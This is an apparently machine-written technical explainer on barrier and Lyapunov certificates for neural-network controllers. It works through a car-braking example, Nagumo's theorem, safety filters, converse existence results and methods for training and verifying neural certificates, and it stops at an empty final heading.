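# Learned barrier and Lyapunov certificates: safety guarantees without a time limit for neural controllers

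## What do barrier and Lyapunov certificates prove, and why for all time?

A barrier certificate is a function of a system's state that proves the system will never enter a set of dangerous states. A Lyapunov certificate is a similar function that proves the system will settle at a chosen target. Control engineers use both on machines whose equations of motion they know, such as cars, aircraft and walking robots. Interest in certificates has grown since neural networks began to control some of these machines. A network may fly a drone very well, but nobody can tell from its weights that it will never hit a wall, and simulations test only a limited number of flights, each of limited length. A certificate covers every flight from every permitted start, with no time limit. The proof requires a condition to hold at every state and relies on some assumptions that it cannot check.

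A barrier certificate proves safety, which means that bad things do not happen. A Lyapunov certificate proves that the system reaches its target in the long run. This is a form of liveness, which means that good things eventually happen. The terms "safety" and "liveness" come from computer science, and *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces safety to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness.

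### The car and the wall

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment. For a car driving straight at a wall, two numbers will do: the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v in metres per second. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes:

dd/dt = −v, dv/dt = u

Here u is the input, the acceleration that the driver or the computer chooses. On a dry road the brakes deliver at most a = 8 m/s², so u cannot go below −8. (Brakes stop a car and do not throw it into reverse, so v never drops below zero.)

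A controller is any rule that chooses the input u based on the state, whether it is three lines of code or a large neural network. The car and its controller together form the closed loop, which has no free input, so its present state determines its whole future. A certificate is a statement about the closed loop, and its proof does not depend on how the controller was made.

A set of states is forward invariant if the system never leaves it once it is inside. This is what "safe" means in the theory. If the car starts in a forward invariant set that contains no crash states, it never crashes.

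The set d > 0, where the car has not hit the wall, fails as a candidate because a car can be inside it and still be certain to leave. A car 10 m from the wall at 20 m/s needs v²/(2d) = 20 m/s² of braking to stop in time, but this car can brake at only 8 m/s². With unlimited braking the set would work, since the car could stop within any distance above zero. Ames and colleagues distinguish more generally between the set of allowed states and a smaller set within it that a controller with limited inputs can keep the system inside.

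Their recipe for finding the smaller set starts from a fallback manoeuvre, such as a swerve or hard braking. From each state, run the manoeuvre forward for ever and record the worst value of the quantity that has to stay positive. That worst value, as a function of the starting state, is h. For the car the manoeuvre is full braking, the quantity is distance, and the worst moment is when the car comes to rest, v²/(2a) metres further on. So

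h = d − v²/(2a)

h is the road left over after an emergency stop. At 20 m/s the car needs 25 m to stop, so h = 0 when 25 m of road remain. At 10 m/s it needs 6.25 m. Bigger systems may have no such formula for h. The engineer must then simulate the manoeuvre and differentiate the result numerically, which takes more computation as the number of state variables grows.

### The barrier condition and its proof

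The rate at which h changes follows from the dynamics by the chain rule:

dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u = −v(1 + u/a)

We can derive this without solving for the car's path, and the right-hand side depends only on the present state and input. The whole method relies on this property. Under full braking, u = −a, so dh/dt = 0. A car with 3 m of spare road keeps exactly 3 m until it stops. A car at h = 0 stays at h = 0 and stops touching the wall, so it never crosses the edge under full braking.

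The general result about edges is Nagumo's theorem of 1942. Under mild conditions, the set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state where h = 0. At the edge, in other words, the motion must not point outwards. The modern barrier condition extends this to the interior of the set:

dh/dt ≥ −αh, for some constant α > 0

Far from the edge h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. The proof takes two lines. Multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

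d/dt [e^(αt) h] = e^(αt) (dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0

So e^(αt) h never drops below its starting value h(0), which gives h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt). If h(0) ≥ 0, then h(t) ≥ 0 after ten seconds and after ten years. The time t appears in the conclusion, but the condition that somebody has to check contains no t at all. (The constant α can give way to any strictly increasing function α(h) with α(0) = 0. Authors also differ on the sign: Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, put the safe side at h ≤ 0, which turns the inequalities round and changes nothing else.)

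The "mild conditions" include the requirement that the gradient of h be non-zero wherever h = 0. Without it, a system can satisfy Nagumo's condition on dh/dt and still leave the set. For example, if dx/dt = 1 and h = −x³, the set h ≥ 0 is x ≤ 0. At x = 0 the derivative dh/dt = −3x² is zero, which satisfies the condition, yet the system moves straight out of the set. The condition misses this because the gradient of h is zero at that point, which makes dh/dt zero whichever way the system moves. Ames and colleagues left this requirement unstated in their earlier version of the theorem and added it in 2019. For the car, the gradient is (1, −v/a), which is never zero.

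The guarantee can also fail if the dynamics allow more than one solution from the same state. If dx/dt = 2√|x|, a system at x = 0 may stay there for ever, but x = t² solves the same equation and leaves. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) shows that Nagumo dealt with both possibilities. One of his theorems gives a condition under which at least one solution stays in the set. Another adds a bound on how fast the dynamics change from one state to a neighbouring one (a Lipschitz condition), which ensures that every solution stays. Neural networks with the usual activation functions satisfy such a bound, so this problem seldom matters for them.

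In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) point out that the guarantee lasts only as long as the solution exists, and that in some closed loops the state goes to infinity in finite time. This cannot happen if the set h ≥ 0 is closed and bounded, because the certificate keeps the state inside that set.

### The Lyapunov conditions

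A Lyapunov function V behaves like the energy of a system with friction. It must satisfy three conditions on some region around the target state:

- V = 0 at the target.
- V > 0 everywhere else.
- dV/dt < 0 everywhere except at the target.

A sublevel set, the states with V ≤ c, is invariant if it lies entirely inside the region, because leaving it would require V to rise above c, and V only decreases.

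If the sublevel set is closed and bounded, the state also converges to the target. V decreases and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit L. If L were positive, the state would always stay in the region where V is between L and V(0). On that region dV/dt has a largest value, which is negative, say −m. V would then decrease by at least m every second and would be below zero after V(0)/m seconds, which is impossible. So L = 0 and the state approaches the target. Every such sublevel set therefore lies within the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the closed loop converges. With the stronger condition dV/dt ≤ −cV for some constant c > 0, the argument from the barrier proof gives V(t) ≤ V(0) e^(−ct), which also provides a rate of convergence.

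A Lyapunov function can prove that a system reaches its target without proving that it stays safe on the way. Suppose the state is speed alone, the car brakes in proportion to its speed, u = −0.4v, and V = v². Then dV/dt = −0.8v², which is negative whenever the car is moving, so V proves that the car comes to rest. From 20 m/s, the car initially brakes at the full 8 m/s² and needs 50 m to stop. If the wall is 35 m away, the car hits it at 6 m/s, even though V decreases throughout the approach.

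Lyapunov and barrier functions are still closely related. As Dawson and colleagues remark, every Lyapunov function V gives a family of barrier functions h = c − V, one for each suitable constant c. If all the states with V ≤ c are safe, V also proves safety. Turning a barrier function into a Lyapunov function is neither possible in general nor desirable, because a Lyapunov function restricts the system more. It makes every one of its sublevel sets invariant, so a system that has reached a lower value of V can never return to a higher one, even at a safe state. A barrier function keeps the system inside one set but lets it move freely there.

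### Why a check over T seconds is weaker

Suppose the car is 45 m from the wall, moving toward it at 20 m/s, and the controller does nothing, so u = 0. An engineer simulates two seconds. The test passes because the distance stays positive as it falls from 45 m to 5 m, but the car hits the wall a quarter of a second after the simulation ends.

Extending the simulation to three seconds would catch this crash, but a test of any fixed length can end after a crash has become unavoidable and before it happens. After one second the car was 25 m from the wall with h = 0, its last chance to brake. From then on a crash was unavoidable, although d stayed positive for another 1.25 seconds. When the test ended at two seconds, h was −20, and even with full braking the car would have hit the wall at about 18 m/s. The simulation was correct that no crash occurs within two seconds. A reachability analysis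 computes every state the system can reach within T seconds from a whole set of starting states, so its result is a proof, but also only up to T.

Even the coasting car that will hit the wall can have a certificate. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Finite-time Safety Verification of Continuous-time Perturbed Deterministic Systems* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies barrier functions that depend on time as well as state and whose conditions apply only from time 0 to T. For this car and T = 2, the function d − v(2 − t) meets such conditions. It starts at 45 − 40 = 5, stays constant along the motion, and is never positive at the wall. This proves only that the car does not hit the wall before t = 2. A certificate whose function and conditions depended on the state alone would have no such time limit.

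Forward invariance works like proof by induction. The base case is that the system starts inside the set, and the inductive step is that motion from any state in the set does not lead out of it. The same step applies again from each new state, without limit, so the system never leaves the set. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, notes that researchers in program verification call a set with these two properties an inductive invariant. Safety also requires that the set contain no unsafe state.

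### Control barrier functions and the safety filter

The certificates so far check a given controller, whereas a control barrier function defines which inputs a controller may choose. It is a function h for which, at every state, at least one permitted input satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh. Any sufficiently smooth controller that always chooses such an input keeps the system in the set where h ≥ 0.

For the car, the condition −v(1 + u/a) ≥ −αh rearranges to

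u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

Full braking is always allowed when h ≥ 0, because it gives dh/dt = 0. The set of allowed inputs is therefore never empty there, so h is a control barrier function on the set h ≥ 0. At v = 20 m/s, the limits on u, in m/s², are as follows.

| Distance d | Spare road h | Limit with α = 0.5 | Limit with α = 1 | Limit with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | u ≤ −4 | u ≤ 0 | u ≤ 8 |
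| 35 m | 10 m | u ≤ −6 | u ≤ −4 | u ≤ 0 |
| 25 m | 0 m | u ≤ −8 | u ≤ −8 | u ≤ −8 |

With α = 1, the car may hold its speed at 45 m, must brake at half strength at 35 m, and must brake fully at 25 m. The constant α determines how early the car must start braking but doesn't affect where the edge lies.

A safety filter is a program that enforces this limit while it changes the controller's wishes as little as possible. At each instant it takes the proposed input k(x) and solves

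minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

For systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, which include most vehicles and robots, dh/dt is linear in u. The problem is then a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve very fast. Ames and colleagues reported in 2016 that such controllers had run at 200 to 1,000 updates a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars. The term "safety filter" is now common. *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023), for instance, uses it for a program that corrects a controller meant to smooth mixed traffic. The car doesn't need an optimiser, because the filter just passes on the lower of the proposed u and the limit from the table. If a neural network proposes u = −6 at 35 m, the filter leaves it unchanged, but it would replace u = +2 with −4.

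This approach suits neural controllers because the proof concerns h and the filter, so the network can be opaque. The hard part is then finding h.

An early simulation of adaptive cruise control by the same group shows the problem with an h that leaves out the car's physical limits. The controlled car started at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car doing 10 m/s, and had a target speed of 22 m/s. The barrier function was h = D − 1.8v, where D is the gap between the cars and v is the controlled car's speed. It comes from an old driving rule that the gap in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in km/h. The gap never fell below this minimum, but the proof had assumed unlimited force at the wheels, and the car's acceleration and braking exceeded the usual comfort bounds. The group then derived new barrier functions that take the bounds into account. For keeping a car in its lane, their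 function is the allowed offset from the lane centre, about 0.9 m, minus the car's current offset in the direction of drift, minus its sideways stopping distance, (sideways speed)²/(2 × maximum sideways acceleration).

When h depends only on position, such as when h is the distance d, the input appears in the second derivative of h but not in dh/dt. A standard remedy is to impose a condition on that second derivative (Ames et al., 2019). For the car, this means keeping v ≤ pd for some constant p, so the permitted speed shrinks in proportion to the distance. Staying within this limit may require braking at up to pv. With brakes of 8 m/s² and speeds of up to 20 m/s, p can be no larger than 0.4, so the car at 20 m/s must be at least 50 m away, twice the distance it needs to stop. As in this example, the set a certificate proves invariant is often smaller than the largest one that exists.

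One claimed benefit of control barrier functions, recovery after a disturbance, does not hold for the car. If the condition also holds outside the set, where h is negative, then dh/dt must be positive there and the system moves back toward the set. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical advantage, since noise and modelling errors do push real systems out of the set. But when h < 0 for the car, meeting the condition would require braking harder than the available 8 m/s², so the condition has no solution and the car cannot stop in time.

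### Where the conditions came from

Lyapunov's energy argument dates from the end of the nineteenth century. In 1942, Mitio Nagumo published his theorem on sets that solutions cannot leave, which others later rediscovered, including Bony and Brezis around 1970. Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced the term "barrier certificate" in 2004 in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, which verifies systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. Their certificate is a function whose zero level separates the unsafe region from every trajectory that starts in a given set. A later paper, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, emphasizes that the method doesn't require computing reachable sets explicitly. It also extends the method to random systems, where the certificate bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe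 set.

These early certificates typically required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the region, not only at the edge. That may be acceptable for a finished closed loop, but it is far too strict as a rule for choosing inputs. For the car, −v(1 + u/a) ≥ 0 means u ≤ −8, so a car one kilometre from the wall would have to brake at full force. The first control version of barrier functions had the same flaw. Replacing the 0 with −αh removes it, and this is the main contribution of Ames and his co-authors, although they acknowledge that the literature on viability theory (the study of sets that a well-chosen input can hold) already contained the special case dh/dt ≥ −h. The method has since spread to quadrotors, walking robots and groups of robots, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies it to a fighter jet, the VISTA F-16.

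### When does a certificate exist?

A certificate proves that a system is safe. The converse question is whether every safe system has a certificate. This matters when a search for a certificate fails, because the system could be unsafe, the search could have missed one, or the system could be safe but have no certificate.

In one sense, every safe system has a certificate. Ratschan observes that the set of all states the system ever reaches from its starting states is forward invariant and contains no unsafe states. But checking this set requires knowing everything the system will ever do, and a certificate is meant to prove safety without that knowledge.

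The existence result is weaker for barrier functions. Ratschan uses a strict version of Nagumo's condition, dh/dt > 0 wherever h = 0, and some safe systems have no certificate under that version. For example, a parked car with no engine is safe, but it never moves, so dh/dt is zero for every function h. The car has no safety margin, because even the slightest constant drift toward the wall would eventually make it hit. A system is robustly safe if it stays safe even when its rate of change is off by some small amount ε at every moment. Ratschan proves that a barrier certificate exists if the system is robustly safe, the set of safe states is bounded, and the starting states and unsafe states do not touch.

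Ames and colleagues proved a converse for their non-strict condition. If the set h ≥ 0 is closed and bounded and some controller makes it forward invariant, then h is a control barrier function on that set for a suitable choice of the function α(h). So the −α(h) condition doesn't exclude any bounded set that a controller can keep safe. The converse can fail on unbounded sets, as an example from their 2016 paper shows. In it, dx₁/dt = −x₂/2, dx₂/dt = 1 − x₁³ and h = x₂ − x₁², which gives dh/dt = x₁h + 1. At the edge, where h = 0, dh/dt is 1, so the motion points inwards and the set is invariant. But on the curve h = 1, dh/dt = x₁ + 1, which has no lower bound because x₁ can be arbitrarily negative. No function α(h) can satisfy the condition there, since −α(1) is a single fixed number.

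Li and colleagues found that when the safe set is bounded and contains a closed, bounded starting set, a time-dependent certificate exists if and only if the system is safe up to a fixed horizon T.

These theorems are reassuring but have limited practical use. Ratschan's proof builds the certificate from the time a trajectory takes to reach the boundary of a robustly invariant set, so it requires knowing that set already. None of the theorems guarantees that the certificate is a polynomial of low degree or a neural network of a given size, or that training will find it, so a failed search proves very little about whether one exists. The results do suggest looking for trouble in systems that are safe but have no safety margin.

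### What "for all time" rests on

The two-line proof is valid, but a car with a proved certificate can still hit the wall if any of the following premises is false.

1. The model is right. The proof used dv/dt = u with 8 m/s² of braking available. On a wet road the brakes deliver less, and the theorem is then about some other car.

2. The condition holds at every state of the set. A test at ten million sampled states leaves gaps between the samples, and the closed loop needs only one gap at the edge to get out. This premise is the hard one when h is a neural network, because nobody can verify it by inspection as one can for d − v²/(2a).

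3. The certified controller is the one that runs. The condition is about dh/dt under a particular rule for choosing u. If someone retrains the network afterwards, the old proof does not carry over. Delay counts too. While the car coasts, h falls at v metres per second, so a filter that reacts a tenth of a second late at 20 m/s has lost 2 m of spare road, and a car at the edge had none to lose.

4. The system starts inside the set. At 20 m/s and 20 m from the wall, h = −5. The certificate is still perfectly valid and the car will hit the wall at about 9 m/s.

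5. The written unsafe set contains the harm. The function h knows one obstacle, the wall. It has no term for a child who runs into the road ahead of it, or for the lorry behind, whose driver did not expect the car to brake at 8 m/s². A proof that the car never reaches d = 0 is compatible with both accidents.

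## How is a neural network trained to be a certificate?

The car's certificate took one line of algebra because there is a formula for the stopping distance of a car braking in a straight line. Most machines have no such formula, so an engineer must pick a family of functions with adjustable parameters and search it for one that meets the certificate's conditions at every state.

### From polynomials to networks

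If a linear closed loop, dx/dt = Ax, is stable, it always has a Lyapunov function of the form V = xᵀPx, and standard software computes the matrix P. For polynomial dynamics, engineers use sum-of-squares programming. They make V a polynomial of fixed degree and look for coefficients that make both V and −dV/dt sums of squares of other polynomials. A sum of squares is never negative, so the decomposition proves that V ≥ 0 and dV/dt ≤ 0 at all states. The search is also convex, so it cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best.

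Dawson and colleagues note that this method needs polynomial dynamics and that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomials. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) describe three other limits in *Neural Lyapunov Control*. The solvers are numerically sensitive, so their solutions often violate the conditions slightly. Searching for a controller and V together makes the problem nonconvex, because the unknowns of one are multiplied by the unknowns of the other. Some very simple systems converge from every starting state but have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

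Chang et al. made V a neural network in a 2019 NeurIPS paper that much of the later work builds on. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause had used one in 2018 to estimate the region of attraction of a given controller, but they tested relaxed conditions only at sampled states. A network can take shapes that a low-degree polynomial cannot, and it can be used whether or not the dynamics contain a sine. However, the search is no longer convex, and its result no longer comes with a proof.

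### A loss made of violated conditions

Training needs a single number that measures how badly a candidate fails. Chang and colleagues sample states x₁ to x_N from the region of interest and compute

L = (1/N) Σ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, dV/dt(xᵢ)) ] + V(0)²

Each term of the loss L is zero where its condition holds and grows with the violation. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce L. Training needs no labels or simulated trajectories, because the chain rule gives dV/dt from the dynamics and the network's gradient with respect to the state. This gradient must exist everywhere, so the network uses tanh between its layers, which is smooth, instead of the more common ReLU, which has a kink.

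Every true Lyapunov function has L = 0. The converse is false even if we ignore the gaps between samples: the function V = 0 scores a perfect zero and certifies nothing. Small margins inside the max terms rule out this solution. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, use such margins in their loss for barrier functions:

L = Σ max(0, ε₁ − h) + Σ max(0, ε₂ + h) + Σ max(0, ε₃ − dh/dt)

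The first sum runs over sampled starting states, where h should be positive, and the second over sampled unsafe states, where h should be negative. The third runs over samples in a thin band around the edge of the set, |h| ≤ ε₄, where h should be rising.

Zero loss proves nothing about the states between the samples. For the car with 8 m/s² of braking, the true certificate is h = d − v²/16. Suppose that training samples only the speeds 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20 m/s, at any number of distances, and returns

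h = d − v²/16 + 3 sin²(πv/2)

The extra term and its slope are both zero at every even speed. The false candidate therefore has the same value and the same dh/dt as the true one at every sample, so any loss computed from these two quantities is the same for both. At 19 m/s the extra term is 3, and the false candidate accepts a car that has 19.6 m of road left but needs 22.6 m to stop. This car hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

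A margin can make the condition hold between samples too, if the functions do not change too quickly. If dh/dt changes by at most K per unit of distance between states, and every state on the edge lies within a distance r of a sample in the third sum, then a margin of ε₃ = Kr is enough. But the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Zhao and his co-authors used a grid of 28 × 28 = 784 points for a system with two state variables. The same spacing in ten dimensions would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ points.

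The system was a car that moves at constant speed and steers to follow a straight line, with its state given by its distance from the line and its heading error. With all margins at zero, training produced a candidate that still needed correction, but the result passed a formal check after ε₃ was raised to 0.01. The first training stage took an average of 26 seconds on a laptop over five runs, and the check took 8 seconds. The networks were tiny, with 5 hidden neurons for the controller and 10 for the barrier function.

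### Training on counterexamples

A grid wastes most of its points on states where the condition holds comfortably. Counterexample-guided training spends its effort where the candidate fails. In the version of Chang and colleagues it goes like this:

1. Draw 500 or 1,000 random states. Give V random weights, and start the controller from a linear one that standard methods compute for the dynamics close to the target.
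2. Run gradient descent on L until it settles.
3. Hand V and the controller to a solver called dReal, which looks for any state in the region where V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0. It either returns a state or proves that none exists.
4. If it returns a state, add this to the samples and go back to step 2. If it proves that none exists, stop. V is now a verified certificate.

The solver tolerates a small numerical error, so some of the states it returns do not violate the certificate's conditions. These states are harmless because they only add extra samples in step 2. Missing a real violation would make the certificate invalid, but dReal's method rules out that error. The loop is not guaranteed to end, because the network may be too small to represent a certificate, or correcting it at one state may cause a violation at another.

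The four systems below show the scale of the original experiments. The paper's table gives no unit for the times, which are presumably seconds.

| System | State variables | Learning time | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Ducted fan (an aircraft landing in hover) | 6 | 1,455 | 51 |
| Balancing robot with two links | 4 | 6,000 | 458 |

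For the pendulum, the solver confirmed the conditions on a ball of radius 6 around the upright position, while sum-of-squares programming gave an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. Across the examples, the certified regions were reportedly 300% to 600% larger than those of the linear controller.

For the ducted fan and the robot, the Lyapunov conditions were relaxed slightly at the end to keep dReal from running into numerical trouble, so those two proofs establish something a little weaker than the original conditions. In all four cases, the solver skipped a small ball around the target, where V and dV/dt are so close to zero that rounding errors can flip their signs. The proofs therefore show that the state reaches the ball, but not that it converges to the target.

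Later work has closed the second gap. The dynamics are almost linear very near the target, so a quadratic argument works there. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses this argument in a ball around the target and a solver in the region outside it. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) does much the same.

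### Training the controller too

Steps 1 and 2 change the controller along with V, because a fixed controller may have no certificate, or only one for a small region. The loss contains dV/dt, which depends on the control inputs, so the gradient of the loss also shows how to change the controller to make V fall faster.

Chang and his co-authors found it hard to learn good controllers from random parameters, so they started with the linear controller, and their final controllers were almost always linear too. The loss measures only stability, so a slow controller with a valid V scores as well as a fast one unless the engineer adds a separate reward for performance, which Dawson and colleagues describe as an option.

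Some conditions don't need training at all if the shape of the network guarantees them. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos use

V(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(0)‖² + xᵀPx

where φ is a network and P a positive definite matrix. This V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else whatever the weights are, so training has only to make dV/dt negative. *PolarNet* (2026) goes further and uses a network whose output has a single critical point, meaning a single point with zero gradient. Every strict Lyapunov function has this property, since dV/dt would be zero at a second critical point.

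### Input limits

For a fixed controller, limits on the control inputs are easy to respect. Hu and colleagues pass the network's output through tanh, which stays between −1 and 1, and scale the result to the motors' limits.

A control barrier function is harder to train, because at every state on the edge, at least one permitted input must keep the system inside. The early cruise-control design failed this requirement because its safety filter relied on more braking than passengers would accept. Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, put the requirement into the loss. At each state on the edge, they compute the highest dh/dt that any permitted input achieves. If it is negative, no permitted input can keep the system inside, and the loss is the amount by which it falls below zero. This takes little computation because dh/dt is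 linear in the input, so its maximum lies at a corner of the permitted set. For a quadcopter, it is enough to try every combination of the four rotors being off or at full power.

The function h is a hand-written safety margin minus (n(x) − n(x_e))², where n is the network and x_e is a state that the engineer knows to be safe, such as level hover. The subtracted amount is never negative, so training can shrink the set but cannot add unsafe states to it. The amount is zero at x_e, so the set always contains at least that state. A second term in the loss rewards a larger set, because training could otherwise reduce the loss by keeping only a few states.

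A "critic" replaces the solver and looks for violations. It takes 500 states on the edge, moves each one 20 small steps along the edge in the direction that increases the shortfall, and passes the worst ones to the learner. Working on many states at once was essential because, with a batch of one, each repair caused a new violation elsewhere and training never finished.

The test system was a simulated quadcopter balancing a pendulum. It had ten state variables and four inputs, and it had to keep the combined tilt of the quadcopter and pendulum below 45 degrees.

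| Method | Edge states with a permitted safe input | Simulated runs that stayed inside | Size of set (learned set = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned barrier function | 99.0% | 99.0–99.6% | 1 |
| Hand-designed barrier function | 78.7% | 78.7–80.3% | 53.9 |
| Planning ahead at every step (safe model-predictive control) | not measured | 99.1–99.5% | 0.08 |

The hand-designed set is huge because it includes spins from which the craft cannot recover. Training the learned function took about two hours according to the paper's main text, but an average of 14 hours over five random starts according to the appendix.

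These are very good results for a candidate, but they are not a proof. Liu and colleagues state that they gave up formal guarantees for the sake of scale. Each simulated run stopped just after the system first reached the edge. If 1% of such visits end outside the set, and the visits are independent, about 63% of systems will have left it after a hundred visits, a number that a flight of a few minutes could easily include.

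### Small certified regions

A valid Lyapunov function V may certify only a small region around the target. One cause is that most methods first find a region where the conditions hold and then fit the largest sublevel set of V inside it. If V has an awkward shape, this set can be a small part of the region. Chang and colleagues added a term to the loss that regulates how quickly V rises with distance from the target. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos count the grid points in the certified region, where a grid point x belongs to the region if dV/dt is negative at every grid point where V is at most V(x). Their loss is minus this count, smoothed so that gradient descent can minimize it. They then check the result with dReal, since the conditions could still fail between grid points.

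Another cause is the choice of training region, which must happen before anybody knows the region of attraction. If the training region is too large, it contains states that never converge, and no V can satisfy the conditions there. If it is too small, the certificate is small as well. Zubov's equation helps with this choice, because its solution marks the exact boundary. It requires a function W with W = 0 at the target and

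dW/dt = −ψ(x)(1 − W)

where ψ is a chosen function, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Under mild conditions, W is below 1 on the region of attraction and approaches 1 at its boundary. An example with one state variable is dx/dt = −x + x³, which converges to 0 from every start between −1 and 1 and from nowhere else. Take W = x². Then

dW/dt = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²) = −ψ(1 − W), with ψ = 2x²

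so W solves the equation, and it reaches 1 exactly at x = −1 and x = 1.

For larger systems nobody can solve the equation by hand, but simulations give approximate values of W. Dividing by 1 − W and integrating along a trajectory that starts at x₀ gives

W(x₀) = 1 − exp(−∫ψ dt)

with the integral taken over the whole future. A run that converges quickly has a small integral and a W near 0. A run that barely converges has a W just below 1, and these are the states that a training set most needs if the certified region is to grow. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) builds a two-stage training method on this idea, and enlarges the training region step by step. The simulations only guide the training. They stop after a finite time, so the function that comes out still needs a check.

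### When nobody knows the safe set

The barrier loss above has a similar weakness, because it needs a list of starting states where h should be positive. If the list includes a state from which failure is unavoidable, no h can meet the loss's requirements. The fallback recipe for the car suggests a way around this. Any controller π that respects the input limits can serve as the fallback manoeuvre, and ℓ(x) denotes the current safety margin, which for the car is the distance to the wall. As before, h(x) is the lowest value that ℓ will ever reach from x under π.

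This h is a control barrier function. As the system follows π, the remaining future is always part of the original future, so its worst moment cannot be worse than the original's. Therefore h never decreases under π, and π's input, which is permitted by assumption, satisfies the barrier condition. No state needs a label, because h itself identifies the states that π can keep safe.

A network can learn this h from short simulations. If a simulation starts at x and lasts s seconds, h(x) must equal the smaller of the lowest ℓ during the simulation and the value of h at its end. The training loss measures the difference between h(x) and that smaller value. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (2023) uses this method. Its largest simulated system was an F-16 jet with 16 state variables, and a hardware test used two quadcopters.

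The set this produces depends on π, and a clumsy controller gives a small one. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability replaces π with the best possible choice of inputs and so finds the largest set that any controller can keep safe. Its h satisfies, at every state,

min( ℓ(x) − h(x), highest dh/dt over permitted inputs ) = 0

So either the present moment is the worst one, or the best input keeps h constant. The car's certificate satisfies this equation. While the car moves, h = d − v²/16 is less than d, and full braking gives dh/dt = 0. The equation is usually solved on a grid of states, and Liu and colleagues put the practical limit of that method at six or seven state variables.

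Training a network to approximate the value function avoids the grid and gives a good candidate certificate, but it loses the guarantee. The exact h has no slack at the edge, where full braking achieves dh/dt = 0 and no control input achieves more. A small approximation error can therefore easily make the highest achievable dh/dt slightly negative there.

### Training with the proof built in

All these methods train the network on individual states, but a verifier has to check whole regions. A common kind of verifier uses bound propagation, which computes bounds on the network's output that hold for every state in a box. These bounds are looser than the true range of outputs, so a network can satisfy every condition and still fail the check. Training on more counterexamples can't fix this, because none exist.

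Certified training uses bounds on dV/dt in the loss. For each box, bound propagation gives an upper bound m on dV/dt that holds everywhere in the box, and the loss is max(0, m) rather than the violation at some point. Training then favours networks that are easy to bound as well as correct. Where m stays positive, the program splits the box in two and bounds each half, which usually gives tighter bounds. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses this splitting, called branch-and-bound, when training controllers with Lyapunov functions.

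Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, remove the separate check altogether. Their loss has three parts:

- how far the guaranteed lower limit of h on the starting set falls below zero;
- how far the guaranteed upper limit of h on the unsafe set lies above −ε, for some small ε > 0;
- how far the guaranteed lower limit of dh/dt falls below ε, added up over a collection of small regions that together cover the edge h = 0.

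If the loss is zero, this proves that all three conditions hold at every state they apply to. The third condition is the most difficult because the edge, where h is zero, moves whenever the weights change. In every round of training, the program divides the state space again and discards each piece on which h certainly has no zero. It then bounds the gradient of h and the dynamics on each remaining piece and multiplies the two bounds. The remaining pieces may cover more than the edge, which makes the proof harder to obtain but still valid.

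The experiments used 13 given closed loops with two to nine state variables, and ten random starts for each. Set-based training found a proof every time. The experiments compared it with FOSSIL, which trains networks on counterexamples; PRoTECT, which uses sums of squares; and SynNBC, which combines a training loop with sums of squares. The table gives mean times, and the success rate where it was below 100%.

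| System | State variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | cannot handle it |
| Peruffo 4D | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 0.8 s |
| Peruffo 6D | 6 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s (70%) | 7.7 s |
| Peruffo 8D | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s (80%) | 67.8 s |
| Ratschan 9D | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | cannot handle it |

Set-based training was the fastest of the four tools on nine of the 13 systems. It was slowest relative to FOSSIL on a system with only two state variables but exponential terms in its dynamics, so the form of the dynamics seems to matter more here than the number of state variables.

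The perfect success rate is also partly due to tuning. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried three networks and four ways of dividing the state space on three of the systems. On Peruffo 4D, the simplest network succeeded every time, while deeper ones succeeded between 30% and 90% of the time. On Exponential, the simplest network never succeeded within 10,000 rounds of training. Someone with a new system would not know in advance which network to use. They also prove that the computation needed for one training round grows only polynomially with the size of the network, but the proof treats the number of pieces as fixed, and a complicated edge in many dimensions may need a great many pieces. None of the experiments trained a controller.

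### Formulas from a language model

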